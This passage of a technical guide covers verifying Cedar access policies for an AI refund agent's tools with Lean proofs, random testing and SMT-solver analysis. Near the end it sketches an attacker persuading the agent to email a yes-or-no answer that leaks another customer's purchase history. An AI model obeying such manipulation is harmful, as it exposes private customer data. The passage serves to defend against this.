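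The validator also has two types, True and False, for expressions whose value is certain in advance. Suppose the schema has another action, SearchCatalogue, whose resource is a catalogue without an owner. When the validator checks the ownership policy for that action, the scope becomes `Action::"SearchCatalogue" == Action::"ProcessRefund"`, which has type False. The engine would never evaluate the condition, so the validator skips it. With only an ordinary Boolean type, the validator would report that catalogues have no owner, and the developer would have to work around a false alarm. If a policy has type False for every action, the validator warns that the policy can never apply.

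These types don't track numeric values. If the amount is known to exist, a condition such as `context.input.amount < 200 && context.input.amount > 300` can never be true, but the validator accepts it as an ordinary Boolean. Finding such contradictions takes a solver. The validator also rejects some harmless expressions. Cedar's documentation gives the examples of an empty set and a set that mixes numbers with text, both of which the engine can evaluate.

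Validation is optional, and a policy that passes it can still produce errors such as arithmetic overflow. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, and Context7's copy of the language documentation shows an expression that passes validation but overflows when evaluated. If a forbid policy tests whether an amount plus a shipping fee is at least 500, a call with the largest possible amount and a fee of 1 will overflow, and the engine will ignore the policy. A payment service would presumably refuse such a large amount, but putting the test in a permit policy is safer.

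Missing entities are a more likely problem. If the refund service fails to load order A-1047 into the entity store, `resource.owner` causes an error and Cedar skips the ownership policy. Any customer could then get a refund of less than $500 on that order. In a membership test, a missing entity doesn't cause an error. If the store has no record of a user, `principal in Team::"suspended"` is false, so a forbid policy that relies on it doesn't apply and the error report doesn't show the problem.

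The application must also send requests that match the schema. If it passes the amount as the text "450", the comparison with 500 fails, even though the policy is valid. Under Cedar's security guide, the user is responsible for a schema that describes the data correctly, and the Cedar project is responsible for a correct validator.

### The theorems

The project bases its claim that the engine and validator are correct on a model written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties the team has proved. In the table, decide(P, r, E) is the engine's decision for policies P, request r and entity store E.

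| Property | What the theorem states |
|---|---|
| Forbid trumps permit | (∃ f ∈ forbids(P). eval(f, r, E) = true) ⇒ decide(P, r, E) = deny |
| Default deny | (∀ p ∈ permits(P). eval(p, r, E) ≠ true) ⇒ decide(P, r, E) = deny |
| Explicit allow | decide(P, r, E) = allow ⇒ (∃ p ∈ permits(P). eval(p, r, E) = true) |
| Order independence | Reordering or duplicating policies never changes the decision |
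| Sound slicing | The policies selected by the index give the same decision as the full set |
| Validation soundness | A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error |
| Termination | Every function in the model finishes |

Default deny and explicit allow are equivalent, since the engine can only allow or deny a request. An engine that denied every request would satisfy all seven properties, so they don't ensure that a customer's legitimate refunds go through. That assurance comes from the model's definition of the authorizer, the component that combines the results of the policies. The definition is only a few lines long and reads much like the decision rule above.

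AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* goes through the proof of the first theorem. The proof assumes that some forbid policy is true, replaces the authorizer's name with its definition, and uses a smaller theorem to simplify the result to the statement that the decision is deny.

Validation soundness was much harder to prove. Its proof runs to 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days, while the proofs about the authorizer and the evaluator, which works out the value of expressions, take 347 lines together. The theorem covers only requests and entity stores that conform to the schema, and Cutler and colleagues also require that every entity named in the policy or the request exists in the store. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where the refund service failed to load the order.

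While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates, and writing one revealed that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. The team found the other three while working on the soundness proof. Anyone who relies on these theorems must trust Lean's proof checker, which is deliberately small, and agree that the definitions describe the intended language. The model and the proofs are public, so outsiders can examine both. Checking every proof and compiling the model took about three minutes when Disselkoen and colleagues measured it.

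### Testing the production engine

These theorems are about the Lean model, not the Rust engine that customers run. The team checks the engine against the model by differential random testing, which runs both on the same random inputs and counts any disagreement as a bug. AWS calls this combination of proofs and testing verification-guided development. The team releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

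Disselkoen and colleagues considered and rejected two ways of avoiding this gap. One was to write the whole engine in Lean and run the C code that Lean generates from it, but few programmers know Lean, and faults in generated C code are hard to trace. The other was to prove theorems about the Rust code directly, but they judged that the tools for this weren't ready in 2024, partly because the tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code, partly because the model has no optimizations or detailed error messages. This makes the model easy to read, but it has little in common with the production code beyond their intended behaviour.

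If a random test generator produces policies, entities and requests independently, most policies will refer to attributes that don't exist, and the tests will mainly exercise error-handling code. The team's main generator therefore creates a schema first, then entities that fit the schema, and finally policies and requests that use those entities. A second generator is designed to include conditions with type errors. Each test runs for six hours a day and usually covers millions of inputs.

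Many of those inputs were still trivial. In a typical run of the main generator, 35.5% of the `when` conditions were simply `true` or `false`. The team added another generator for expressions, and only 9.7% of the Boolean expressions it produced were trivial in this way. Chernov, who was not on the team, considered using the 7,600 integration tests that come with Cedar and found many of their policies trivial or deliberately odd. He judged the tests well suited to testing an implementation of Cedar but thought they can't replace real policies.

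By early 2024, random testing had found 21 bugs:

| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust engine and the Lean model reach the same decision | 6 |
| The Rust validator and the Lean validator agree | 4 |
| A policy that is printed as text and read back is unchanged | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A policy that passes validation causes no type error | 3 |

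The last three bugs date from before the team had finished the soundness proof. Several disagreements between the Rust engine and the model concerned network addresses. The engine accepted addresses with octal numbers, which programs interpret in different ways, and the model didn't. The model also wrongly rejected `::`, which is a valid address. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a string, but the engine and the model counted differently, because a character such as "é" can be one symbol on the screen and several bytes in memory. The team decided that the feature would confuse users and removed it.

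Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, all since fixed. In several cases the tests never ran the faulty code, either because the generators produced only well-formed policies or because no test covered that part of the programming interface. Testing also missed the bug that could make the validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. The most worrying bug was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that decides whether Dana is a supervisor. The tests covered this operator but never generated an input that exposed the error.

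That bug shows the limits of the evidence about the production engine. Agreement on millions of random inputs makes a common mistake unlikely, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. This concern is modest for the refund agent, because an attacker can influence the arguments of a tool call but not the policies, and comparing two whole numbers is about the simplest thing the engine does. It matters more for policies that depend on deep team hierarchies, complicated text patterns or network addresses, where the known bugs were.

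The parser, which turns policy text into the structure that the engine evaluates, has 4,114 lines of Rust and no Lean model. The team was unsure what properties they could prove about a parser. If the parser read `<` as `<=`, a correct evaluator would apply the wrong policy and allow a refund of exactly $500. Printing a policy and parsing the output would catch that mistake if the printer wrote `<` correctly, but not if the printer and the parser made matching errors.

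## How can a solver check a policy against every possible request?

A correct engine will enforce a policy even if the policy contains mistakes. The retailer could look for mistakes in its own policies by trying thousands of sample refunds, but a 64-bit amount alone has about 18 quintillion possible values, and an order number can be any text. An SMT solver works on a formula that describes all possible requests at once, so it doesn't have to try them one by one.

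### The refund limit as a formula

Let a be the amount, d the order date and n the current time, both counted in days. Under Cedar's decision rule, the $500 limit policy and the 90-day window policy allow a refund exactly when this formula is true:

```
a < 500  ∧  ¬(d + 90 < n)
```

To check the limit, the analyst adds the case that should be impossible:

```
a < 500  ∧  ¬(d + 90 < n)  ∧  a ≥ 500
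```

The last part contradicts the first for every value of d and n, so the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no solution.

Now a manager wants to reward loyal customers and adds a second permit policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { principal.tier == "gold" };
```

If t is the customer's tier, the formula becomes:

```
(a < 500  ∨  t = "gold")  ∧  ¬(d + 90 < n)  ∧  a ≥ 500
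```

The last part still rules out a < 500, but t = "gold" now makes the first part true even when a is not below 500. The middle part is true if the order is new. One solution is a = 500, t = "gold" and d = n, which describes a gold-tier customer who asks for $500 on an order placed today. The solver can return any solution, so the amount could also have been $1,000,000. The retailer then has to decide whether the policy is wrong or gold-tier customers should have a higher limit.

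A solver makes this argument mechanically. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design. One component treats each comparison as a true-or-false unknown and looks for a combination of values that satisfies the formula. Other components, each specialized in one type of data, check whether the comparisons can have those values at the same time. In the first formula, the only combination to check makes both a < 500 and a ≥ 500 true. The component for integers rejects it, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

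### Translating Cedar policies

Cedar policies also look up attributes, test team membership and sometimes produce errors. The symbolic compiler translates all of this into formulas. It handles each combination of principal type, action and resource type separately and takes the type of every unknown from the schema.

In the encoding that Cutler and colleagues describe, the request becomes a set of unknown constants, called the symbolic request. The entity store needs more work, because the retailer's data changes every day and the result should hold whatever the data is. The compiler therefore represents the store with uninterpreted functions, which the solver may define in any way that satisfies the formula. For the refund service, where each order is a resource and users belong to teams, the main declarations look roughly like this:

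```
(declare-const principal User)
(declare-const resource Order)
(declare-fun Order.attrs (Order) OrderAttrs)
(declare-fun User.ancs (User) (Set Team))
(declare-fun Team.ancs (Team) (Set Team))
```

`Order.attrs` gives every order a record of its attributes. The last two functions give every user and every team its set of ancestors. Each choice of constants and functions describes one possible request together with one possible state of the retailer's data. Leaving errors aside, the conditions translate almost word for word:

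| Cedar condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| `resource.owner == principal` | `(= (owner (Order.attrs resource)) principal)` |
| `principal in Team::"supervisors"` | `(set.member (Team "supervisors") (User.ancs principal))` |

The compiler represents errors with option terms. A translated expression is either `some v`, when evaluation produces the value v, or `none`, when it fails. A policy matches only if its term equals `some true`, so a forbid policy whose evaluation fails doesn't block the request in either the formula or the engine.

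Integers in the formula have 64 bits, as they do in Cedar, so the solver can also find overflows. For example, in the forbid policy that adds a shipping fee to the amount before comparing the sum with 500, the addition overflows when the amount is the largest possible and the fee is 1. The policy's term is then `none`, and the solver can return that refund as a counterexample. An encoding with unlimited integers would have missed it.

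### Ruling out impossible hierarchies

If the solver can define the ancestor functions freely, the analysis can report false alarms. In a real entity store, no team is its own ancestor, and a member of a team also belongs to every team above it. The solver's functions need not follow either rule. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real store satisfies this condition, but the solver can satisfy it by defining a function that puts each team inside the other.

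The direct solution is to add both rules for every possible team:

```
∀t.       t ∉ ancs(t)                              (acyclicity)
∀t₁,t₂.   t₂ ∈ ancs(t₁)  →  ancs(t₂) ⊆ ancs(t₁)    (transitivity)
```

The symbol ∀, read "for all", is a quantifier. Any text can be a team's name, so these two lines apply to infinitely many teams, and the solver can't check them one at a time. With quantifiers the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. In practice the solver would sometimes time out or return "unknown".

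Cedar's compiler instead adds the rules only for entities that the policies can touch. A policy contains a fixed number of expressions that stand for an entity, and together these form its footprint. Apart from the action, the supervisors policy and the ownership policy have a combined footprint of five expressions:

```
principal,  resource,  resource.owner,  resource.handlers,  Team::"supervisors"
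```

Two of these are teams, so the compiler adds two acyclicity constraints. It also adds six transitivity constraints, not counting trivial ones that pair a team with itself. One of the six requires that a principal who belongs to `supervisors` also belongs to every team above it:

```
(=> (set.member supervisors (User.ancs principal))
    (set.subset (Team.ancs supervisors) (User.ancs principal)))
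```

The solver may still produce an impossible hierarchy among other teams, but no policy reads that part of the store, so it can't affect a decision. This approach depends on Cedar's lack of general loops, since a loop could visit any number of entities and the footprint would have no fixed size.

The formulas have no quantifiers and use only 64-bit integers, finite sets, records, uninterpreted functions and a limited set of operations on text. Cutler and colleagues chose this combination because it is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. That procedure may be slow, so a solver can still exceed its time limit on a difficult formula.

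### Turning a solution into a real counterexample

A sound analysis reports that a property holds only if it holds for every possible request, so it never gives false assurance. A complete analysis reports a violation only if some well-formed request violates the property, so it avoids false alarms, which developers learn to ignore.

In 2024 Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that Cedar's encoding was sound and complete. Torlak, an AWS researcher and one of that paper's authors, writes that the paper proof covered only the compiler, for part of the language. There was also no method for turning a solver's solution into an entity store that Cedar could use. Her framework, SymCert, provides one and proves the whole analysis correct in Lean. It has four components:

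| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Symbolic compiler | Translates each policy into a formula |
| Symbolic authorizer | Combines the formulas so that a request needs a matching permit policy and no matching forbid policy |
| Hierarchy enforcer | Finds the footprint and adds the acyclicity and transitivity constraints |
| Counterexample extractor | Converts a solution into a request and a finite entity store |

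Suppose the retailer has removed the gold-tier policy and asks whether the remaining policies deny every refund of $500 or more. The solver finds a solution, because supervisors may approve larger refunds. It could look like this:

| Unknown | Solver's choice |
|---|---|
| Principal | Dana |
| Resource | order A-1047, placed today |
| Amount | 500 |
| Attributes of every order | owner Dana, handlers `kitchen` |
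| Teams above every user | `supervisors` and `staff` |
| Teams above every team | `staff` |

Cedar's engine can't evaluate this solution as it stands, because the last three rows cover every possible order, user and team, while an entity store is a finite list. The solution also makes `staff` its own ancestor, which the constraints didn't prevent because `staff` is outside the footprint.

The extractor first repairs the hierarchy. It finds the entities that the footprint stands for, here Dana, the order, `kitchen` and `supervisors`, and keeps the ancestors the solver assigned them. It gives every other entity an empty set of ancestors, so `staff` is no longer its own ancestor. The extractor then writes an entry for each entity named in the policies, the request or the repaired functions. This list is finite because a solver represents an uninterpreted function as a short table with a default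 value for everything else. The resulting store contains Dana, one order, three teams and the action. The analyst can run it through the ordinary engine and see the refund succeed.

The proof of completeness depends on this conversion because it has to show how to construct a real input for every solution the solver finds. A careless construction would give misleading results. For example, if the extractor left order A-1047 out of the store, the engine would skip the ownership policy, and the counterexample would reflect missing data rather than a flaw in the policies.

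For the same reason, the theorems cover only inputs that include every entity the policies, the request or the store refers to. The documentation of Cedar's proofs calls an input "strongly well-formed" if it meets this condition and its hierarchy obeys the two rules. Torlak explains that without the condition, nearly every interesting property would fail on some store with missing entities. But entities can be missing in a running system, so the application itself has to make sure they are all present.

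### How the proof works

The central theorem is that a translated policy gives the same result as Cedar's evaluator on every matching input. Torlak's team first tried to prove this directly in Dafny, another verification language. That proof took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of Cedar, and was fragile and hard to reuse. SymCert divides the theorem into two simpler properties.

Interpretability means that compiling an expression and then filling in values gives the same result as filling in the values first. For example, the compiler can turn `amount < 500` into a formula with the unknown a, and setting a to 450 then gives true. Compiling `450 < 500` also gives true. Reducibility means that the compiler returns the same value as Cedar's evaluator when an input has no unknowns.

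Let X be the symbolic request and store, I the solver's choice of values, and E the real input that results from filling those values into X. For any expression e, the theorem then follows in two steps:

```
eval(e, E)  =  compile(e, I(X))      by reducibility
            =  I(compile(e, X))      by interpretability
```

In Lean, this last part of the proof takes four lines. Most of the work is in proving the two properties, which relies on small proofs about "factory functions". Each factory function builds one kind of term and simplifies it where possible, for example by removing a double negation. All of SymCert's components build their formulas with these functions, so a proof about one function can be reused for every component. The proofs caught subtle bugs caused by the simplifications and error handling.

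### Effort and speed

Adding an analysis takes little work once the framework exists. Torlak modelled five analyses from an AWS service, including one that checks whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. The models took 39 lines and the proofs 512, and writing both took one working day. The framework itself took another 158 hours to model and 505 hours to prove correct.

To measure speed, she ran a demonstration tool that checked every policy, alone and in pairs, in the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. In each application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The longest full run took 7 seconds for 448 queries. Even in the developers' own examples, the tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications, where one policy made another redundant or hid its effect. Such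 mistakes aren't necessarily security holes.

None of these applications has more than 15 policies, so we can infer little from the results about a company with hundreds. In an earlier test, also on small examples, Cutler and colleagues compared whole sets of policies before and after a rewrite. Encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Each new feature of Cedar needs its own translation and proofs. A developer who was new to Lean took 8 days to add dates and durations, which the window policy uses, to SymCert. Entity tags, which are named values attached to users or objects, took 4 days. Entity types with a fixed list of members took only a few minutes because SymCert already treated actions the same way. These numbers all come from Amazon, but the models and proofs are public.

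### What still needs trust

Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct. If the solver finds a counterexample, the analyst can check it by running it through the engine. If the solver reports that none exists, there is nothing to run, and a bug in the solver could hide a loophole. This is a real concern because, according to Barbosa and colleagues, such solvers contain a few hundred thousand lines of heavily optimized code that changes often.

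Their remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the steps by which the solver reached its answer. A separate checker of a few thousand lines of code can verify every step, so users don't have to trust the solver. They built this into cvc5, the solver Torlak used in her tests, and one of their examples is an AWS access policy. SymCert's theorems don't depend on such certificates, so a retailer that wanted this assurance would have to add the check.

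AWS's production program also differs from the one in the proofs. Developers rewrote SymCert and the five analyses in Rust, and AWS compares the Rust version with the Lean original in daily random tests. Cedar's engine relies on the same kind of testing. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announces the symbolic compiler's open-source release, promises that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". This is proved for the Lean model, but only well tested for the Rust engine. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) compares Cedar with its own method, which generates verified C code for a narrower range of rules, and concludes that both approaches change what must be trusted without eliminating the need for trust.

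### Earlier policy analysis

Solver-based analysis of access policies is about two decades old. Much of the early work dealt with XACML, a policy standard based on XML. Margrave, a tool from 2005, could show which decisions a change to a policy would affect, but it supported only a limited part of XACML. In 2008 Graham Hughes and Tevfik Bultan translated another part of XACML into true-or-false formulas and searched for violations only up to a fixed bound. Their analysis was unsound because it could miss violations beyond that bound.

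Amazon's first system of this type was Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented in 2018. It analyzes the policies that control access to AWS's own cloud services. As with Cedar, a request needs a matching allow statement and no matching deny statement, so the formula has the same shape:

```
(S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ …)  ∧  ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)
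```

Each S stands for an allow statement and each D for a deny statement. Users express a requirement as a second policy that allows the most they want to permit. Zelkova then checks whether the first policy allows anything that the second doesn't. The refund limit can be written as a single second policy that permits refunds under $500. In one of the paper's examples, a policy lets everyone read a course folder but bars students from reading the exam answers. The analysis shows that this policy also lets any stranger read the other files in the folder, such as the class roster.

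Zelkova's formulas consist largely of text patterns with wildcards, which makes them very hard to solve in the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that, in practice, Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. *Zelkova*, a talk about running the system, reports that it later handled more than a billion queries a day. AWS's cloud policies have no team hierarchies or entity stores, so they are simpler than Cedar's. Even so, Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, and nobody has verified it formally.

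Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar tool for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which developers use to write conditions for systems such as Kubernetes. CEL policies can call custom functions that the tool has no formula for. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the tool returns "Inconclusive" to avoid a false alarm. It also checks nested data only to a depth that the user sets. Cedar's designers avoided both limitations by leaving features out of the language.

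## Which properties of a tool policy can be proved before an agent runs?

To use a solver, the retailer has to express each concern about its policies as a statement about all possible requests. Some statements make sense for any policy, such as "this policy can apply to at least one request", so a tool can check them without knowing what the retailer wants. The retailer must supply others, such as a refund limit.

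Let x be an input, consisting of a request and the entity store. In the table, matches(p, x) means that policy p evaluates to true on x, and allows(P, x) means that Cedar's decision rule allows x under the policies P.

Each statement must hold for every x, and the arrow → means "implies":

| Check | Statement |
|---|---|
| Policy p never applies | ¬matches(p, x) |
| Policy p always applies | matches(p, x) |
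| Permit q makes permit p redundant | matches(p, x) → matches(q, x) |
| Forbid f cancels permit p | matches(p, x) → matches(f, x) |
| Policies P deny an action completely | ¬allows(P, x) |
| P and Q are equivalent | allows(P, x) ⇔ allows(Q, x) |
| Q is at least as permissive as P | allows(P, x) → allows(Q, x) |
| P keeps refunds below $500 | allows(P, x) → amount(x) < 500 |

As in the symbolic compiler, each check covers one action, one principal type, and one resource type, and assumes a complete entity store.

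### One policy at a time

AWS's May 2026 post describes a refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The author meant "or", and because a customer has only one tier, the policy never applies. If it is a permit policy, customers who can't get refunds soon complain. The same mistake is more dangerous in a forbid policy, because the policy blocks nothing and nobody complains.

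Another of AWS's examples permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items, has fewer than 100 items, or comes from a platinum customer, so every order qualifies. A policy that always applies can be intentional, for instance on a tool that searches a public catalogue, so someone still has to judge whether it is a mistake.

This check also considers inputs that never occur in practice. If the discount policy required at least one item, it would cover every real order, but the check would not flag it because the solver would find an order of zero items that doesn't match.

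Cedar can also check that a policy never causes an evaluation error. This check catches problems that the validator misses, such as overflow. It is worth running on every forbid policy, because an error in one can let through a request that the policy was meant to block.

### Policies that interfere with each other

Suppose one of the retailer's policies permits all refunds under $500 and another permits refunds under $100 for gold customers. The gold policy is redundant because the general policy already permits those refunds. This does no harm until someone tries to suspend refunds for gold customers by deleting the gold policy. The general policy would still permit them.

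A forbid policy can also cancel a permit policy. In AWS's example, one policy permits gold customers refunds under $100, and another forbids gold and platinum customers refunds under $500. If t is the tier and a is the amount, the solver looks for a request that the permit policy matches and the forbid policy doesn't:

```
t = "Gold"  ∧  a < 100  ∧  ¬(t ∈ {"Gold", "Platinum"}  ∧  a < 500)
```

Gold is in the set, and an amount below 100 is also below 500, so the expression in parentheses is true whenever the first two conditions hold. The formula therefore has no solution, and the permit policy has no effect. Checking each policy separately would not reveal this, because each one matches some requests.

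AWS concludes that the forbid policy blocks all refunds to gold customers. That is true for these two policies, because neither permits a gold refund of $500 or more. With a third policy that permitted gold refunds up to $1,000, a gold customer could get $600 back but not $60. Perhaps the policy writer meant to forbid refunds of $500 or more and reversed the comparison. The solver can show that the policies conflict, but not which one is wrong.

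On their own, these two policies also deny the refund action completely. If the retailer adds its general policy for refunds under $500, customers in other tiers can get refunds. The check for total denial then finds nothing, even though gold and platinum customers still can't get refunds.

Checking policies in pairs can miss redundancy that several policies cause together. Suppose one policy permits refunds below $300 and another permits refunds from $300 to $499. A third policy that permits all refunds under $500 adds nothing, but neither of the first two makes it redundant on its own. To detect this, the analyst can remove the third policy and check whether the remaining set is equivalent to the original. The same method can detect a permit policy that has no effect because several forbid policies together cover everything it permits.

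A policy that has no effect may be intentional. The retailer might keep a policy that forbids refunds over $1,000, even though no policy currently permits them, in case a later policy permits them by mistake.

### Comparing two versions

To compare an old set of policies with a new one, the solver checks for permissions in each set that the other lacks. AWS gives names to the four possible results:

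| Does the new set allow everything the old one did? | Did the old set allow everything the new one does? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| No | No | Incomparable |

The May post applies this to an edit that is easy to misread. A policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. The edit adds a condition to the exception, which now applies only if the order also has more than 200 items. If q is the quantity and L means that the order includes limited editions, the two versions are:

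```
old:   q ≥ 50  ∧  ¬L
new:   q ≥ 50  ∧  ¬(L  ∧  q > 200)
```

The new version has more conditions, so it looks stricter. But the extra condition makes the exception harder to meet, which widens the permit policy. Requests that the new version allows and the old one denied are the solutions of this formula:

```
q ≥ 50  ∧  L  ∧  q ≤ 200
```

Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items is a solution, such as an order of 73 limited-edition items. The new set still allows every discount the old one did, because both allow every order of at least 50 items without limited editions. The tool therefore reports that the new set is more permissive for discounts. It also reports that the two sets are equivalent for refunds, which confirms that the edit didn't affect them.

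The effect of an extra condition, joined with `&&`, depends on where the author puts it:

| | Added to `when` | Added to `unless` |
|---|---|---|
| Permit policy | The set allows the same or less | The set allows the same or more |
| Forbid policy | The set allows the same or more | The set allows the same or less |

Comparison can also check whether reorganizing policies changes what they allow. In an example from AWS's announcement of Cedar Analysis, a policy lets people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits it into three policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the public-image policy makes the two versions equivalent.

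The result "more permissive" doesn't show how much more the new policy set allows. An edit that allows one unusual request gets the same label as one that removes the refund limit.

Cedar's documentation also warns that any two sets containing only forbid policies are equivalent, because neither allows anything. If an analyst compares a file containing the 90-day forbid policy with one where someone has typed 9 instead of 90, the result is "equivalent". To detect the difference, the analyst has to include the permit policies or use the check that compares which requests each policy matches.

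### The retailer's own rules

Zelkova's method of writing a requirement as a second policy also works in Cedar. For the refund service, where orders are resources and supervisors can approve larger refunds, the retailer could write this file, called `ceiling.cedar`:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

permit (principal in Team::"supervisors", action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
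when { context.input.amount < 2000 };
```

Assume that the amount is now a required argument. Cedar's standard command-line program can then check whether the current policies stay within the ceiling:

```
cedar symcc --schema refunds.cedarschema \
  --principal-type User \
  --action 'Action::"ProcessRefund"' \
  --resource-type Order \
  implies --policies1 current.cedar --policies2 ceiling.cedar
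```

When the retailer first writes the ceiling, this may only confirm what a careful reader could already see. It is more useful months later, when the file of current policies has grown and someone adds a permit policy for gold customers without an amount limit. The command then prints a request that exceeds the ceiling.

Checking other rules takes more programming. Suppose the retailer wants to be sure that if the policies allow a refund, they also allow a smaller one on the same order. This check would catch the gold-tier policies that allow $600 but not $60, but it compares decisions on two different requests, which none of the ready-made checks does. Cedar (2025) provides the symbolic compiler as a programming library, so a developer could encode two requests that differ only in the amount and have the solver look for a violation. The developer would also have to establish that this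 new analysis is correct, because Cedar's published theorems each cover one request at a time.

### Which tool runs which check?

Cedar Analysis includes a demonstration command-line tool, which AWS describes as a reference implementation that performs only some of the possible analyses. The `symcc` command in the standard Cedar command-line program offers eleven checks. AgentCore runs its own analysis when someone adds or changes a policy.

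| Check | Cedar Analysis tool | `cedar symcc` | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never applies | Permit policies | Yes | Yes |
| Always applies | Not among the listed checks | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant or cancelled permit | Yes | One pair at a time | Yes |
| Total denial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of two sets | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed checks |
| Custom ceiling | Through comparison | Through comparison | Not among the listed checks |
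| Relation between two requests | User must build it | User must build it | Not among the listed checks |

The source code of version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line program shows that each `symcc` run covers only one combination of principal type, action and resource type, so a retailer with 30 tools needs a script to check every combination. The program ignores policy templates and prints a warning, so a clean result doesn't cover permissions that the application creates from templates. It also returns a success exit code even when a property doesn't hold. An automated build therefore needs to read the printed result, because checking only the exit code would let faulty policies through.

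According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore first checks a new policy against the schemas of all gateways that use the policy engine. It then analyzes the policy together with all existing ones, looking for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. By default, AgentCore rejects the new policy if this analysis finds any.

The policy author can turn this off with the `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` setting. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what the setting does. According to *Policy create and update*, only the schema checks run, but according to *CreatePolicy*, the analysis still runs but doesn't block the policy. In both accounts, a policy with a logical error can go into use.

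The setting has legitimate uses. For example, one of AWS's tutorials includes an emergency policy that forbids all refunds. The analysis is designed to catch total denials like this one, so AgentCore may reject the policy by default, and a retailer should check for this before an emergency.

AgentCore can also draft policies from plain English, and each draft comes with findings about it, according to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*. PolicyLayer, which makes a proxy for MCP tools, lists the possible labels for these findings, including `ALLOW_ALL`, `ALLOW_NONE`, `DENY_ALL` and `DENY_NONE`. These four appear to correspond to permit and forbid policies that always or never apply.

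### What a clean report leaves open

A policy can pass every general check and still be wrong. If the author types 5000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the policy still applies to some requests and not others, and it doesn't conflict with anything. The simplest way to catch the error is to test the policy on a few requests with known answers, such as $499 allowed and $500 denied, written from the original rule by someone who knows the business. Running the policy in log-only mode can then show how it would have affected real calls.

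The retailer's own checks cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A retailer might limit refunds but forget that its agent can also apply discounts, and a 100% discount costs as much as a full refund. The schema lists every tool and argument, so the retailer can use it as a checklist. For each argument, it can consider the most damaging value the agent could send and whether the policies allow it. The retailer can also compare each new version of the policies with the last approved one, which reveals any added permission, including kinds that nobody thought to prohibit.

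All results depend on the schema. Suppose the agent's only tools search the catalogue and look up deliveries, and the retailer permits employees to use every tool. If the retailer later adds ProcessRefund, the unchanged policy lets employees issue refunds of any size, even though the earlier analysis was correct for the earlier schema. The retailer should rerun the checks whenever the list of tools changes, and name the permitted tools in the policy instead of permitting all of them.

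A counterexample may also describe data that never occurs. Suppose the retailer checks that nobody can approve a refund of $500 or more on their own order, and the solver finds a violation in which the supervisor Dana approves a $500 refund on an order she placed. If employees can't buy from the store, the policy allows this case but it never arises in practice. The retailer could rule it out by declaring employees and customers as separate types in the schema and letting only customers own orders, but the application would then have to keep the two kinds of account separate. If employees can shop there, the policy is missing a rule.

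When the model writes a value, even an absurd one can reach the policy engine. In the gateway example, the model writes the order date, so it could submit a date next year. The retailer should dismiss a counterexample with an absurd value only if some other component reliably rejects that value.

### Several calls, and information leaks

Suppose the retailer wants to limit each customer to $500 in refunds per day. A customer asks for $450 on order A-1047 and later for $450 on order A-1052. There are three cases to consider:

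| Refunds requested that day | Should both the policies and the daily limit allow them? |
|---|---|
| A-1047 only | Yes |
| A-1052 only | Yes |
| Both | No, because the total is $900 |

Cedar policies decide each request separately. To get the first two cases right, they have to allow both requests, so they also allow both on the same day. If neither the requests nor the entity store records the earlier refund, no set of policies gets all three cases right.

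The application can supply the missing fact by adding an attribute such as `refundedToday`. The limit then becomes a statement about single requests, which a solver can check:

```
allows(P, x)  →  refundedToday(x) + amount(x) ≤ 500
```

The proof would not cover whether the application calculates the total correctly.

Information leaks are harder to express. Suppose the agent can read order histories and send emails, and an attacker wants to know whether customer `cust-22` has bought a blood glucose monitor. He persuades the agent to email him "yes" if she has and "no" if she hasn't. A policy can't recognize either email as a leak, because both words also answer many harmless questions. The email leaks information because it would have been different if her order history had been different.

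Stated precisely, this property requires the attacker to receive the same emails in any two runs of the agent that differ only in the customer's history. The earlier rule about smaller refunds also compares two requests, but the policies alone determine both decisions, and the solver has formulas for the policies. Here the result also depends on how the model turns an order history into an email, and the solver has no formula for that.

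The retailer can instead enforce two stricter rules about single requests. The agent may read only the logged-in customer's orders, and it may send emails only to that customer. A solver can check both rules if the requests identify the owner of each order and the recipient of each email. The attacker can't use these tools to learn about `cust-22`, because the agent can't read her history in his session. The rules also block some harmless requests, such as an email telling a friend that a gift is on its way.

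## How does Rego differ, and what can be proved about it?

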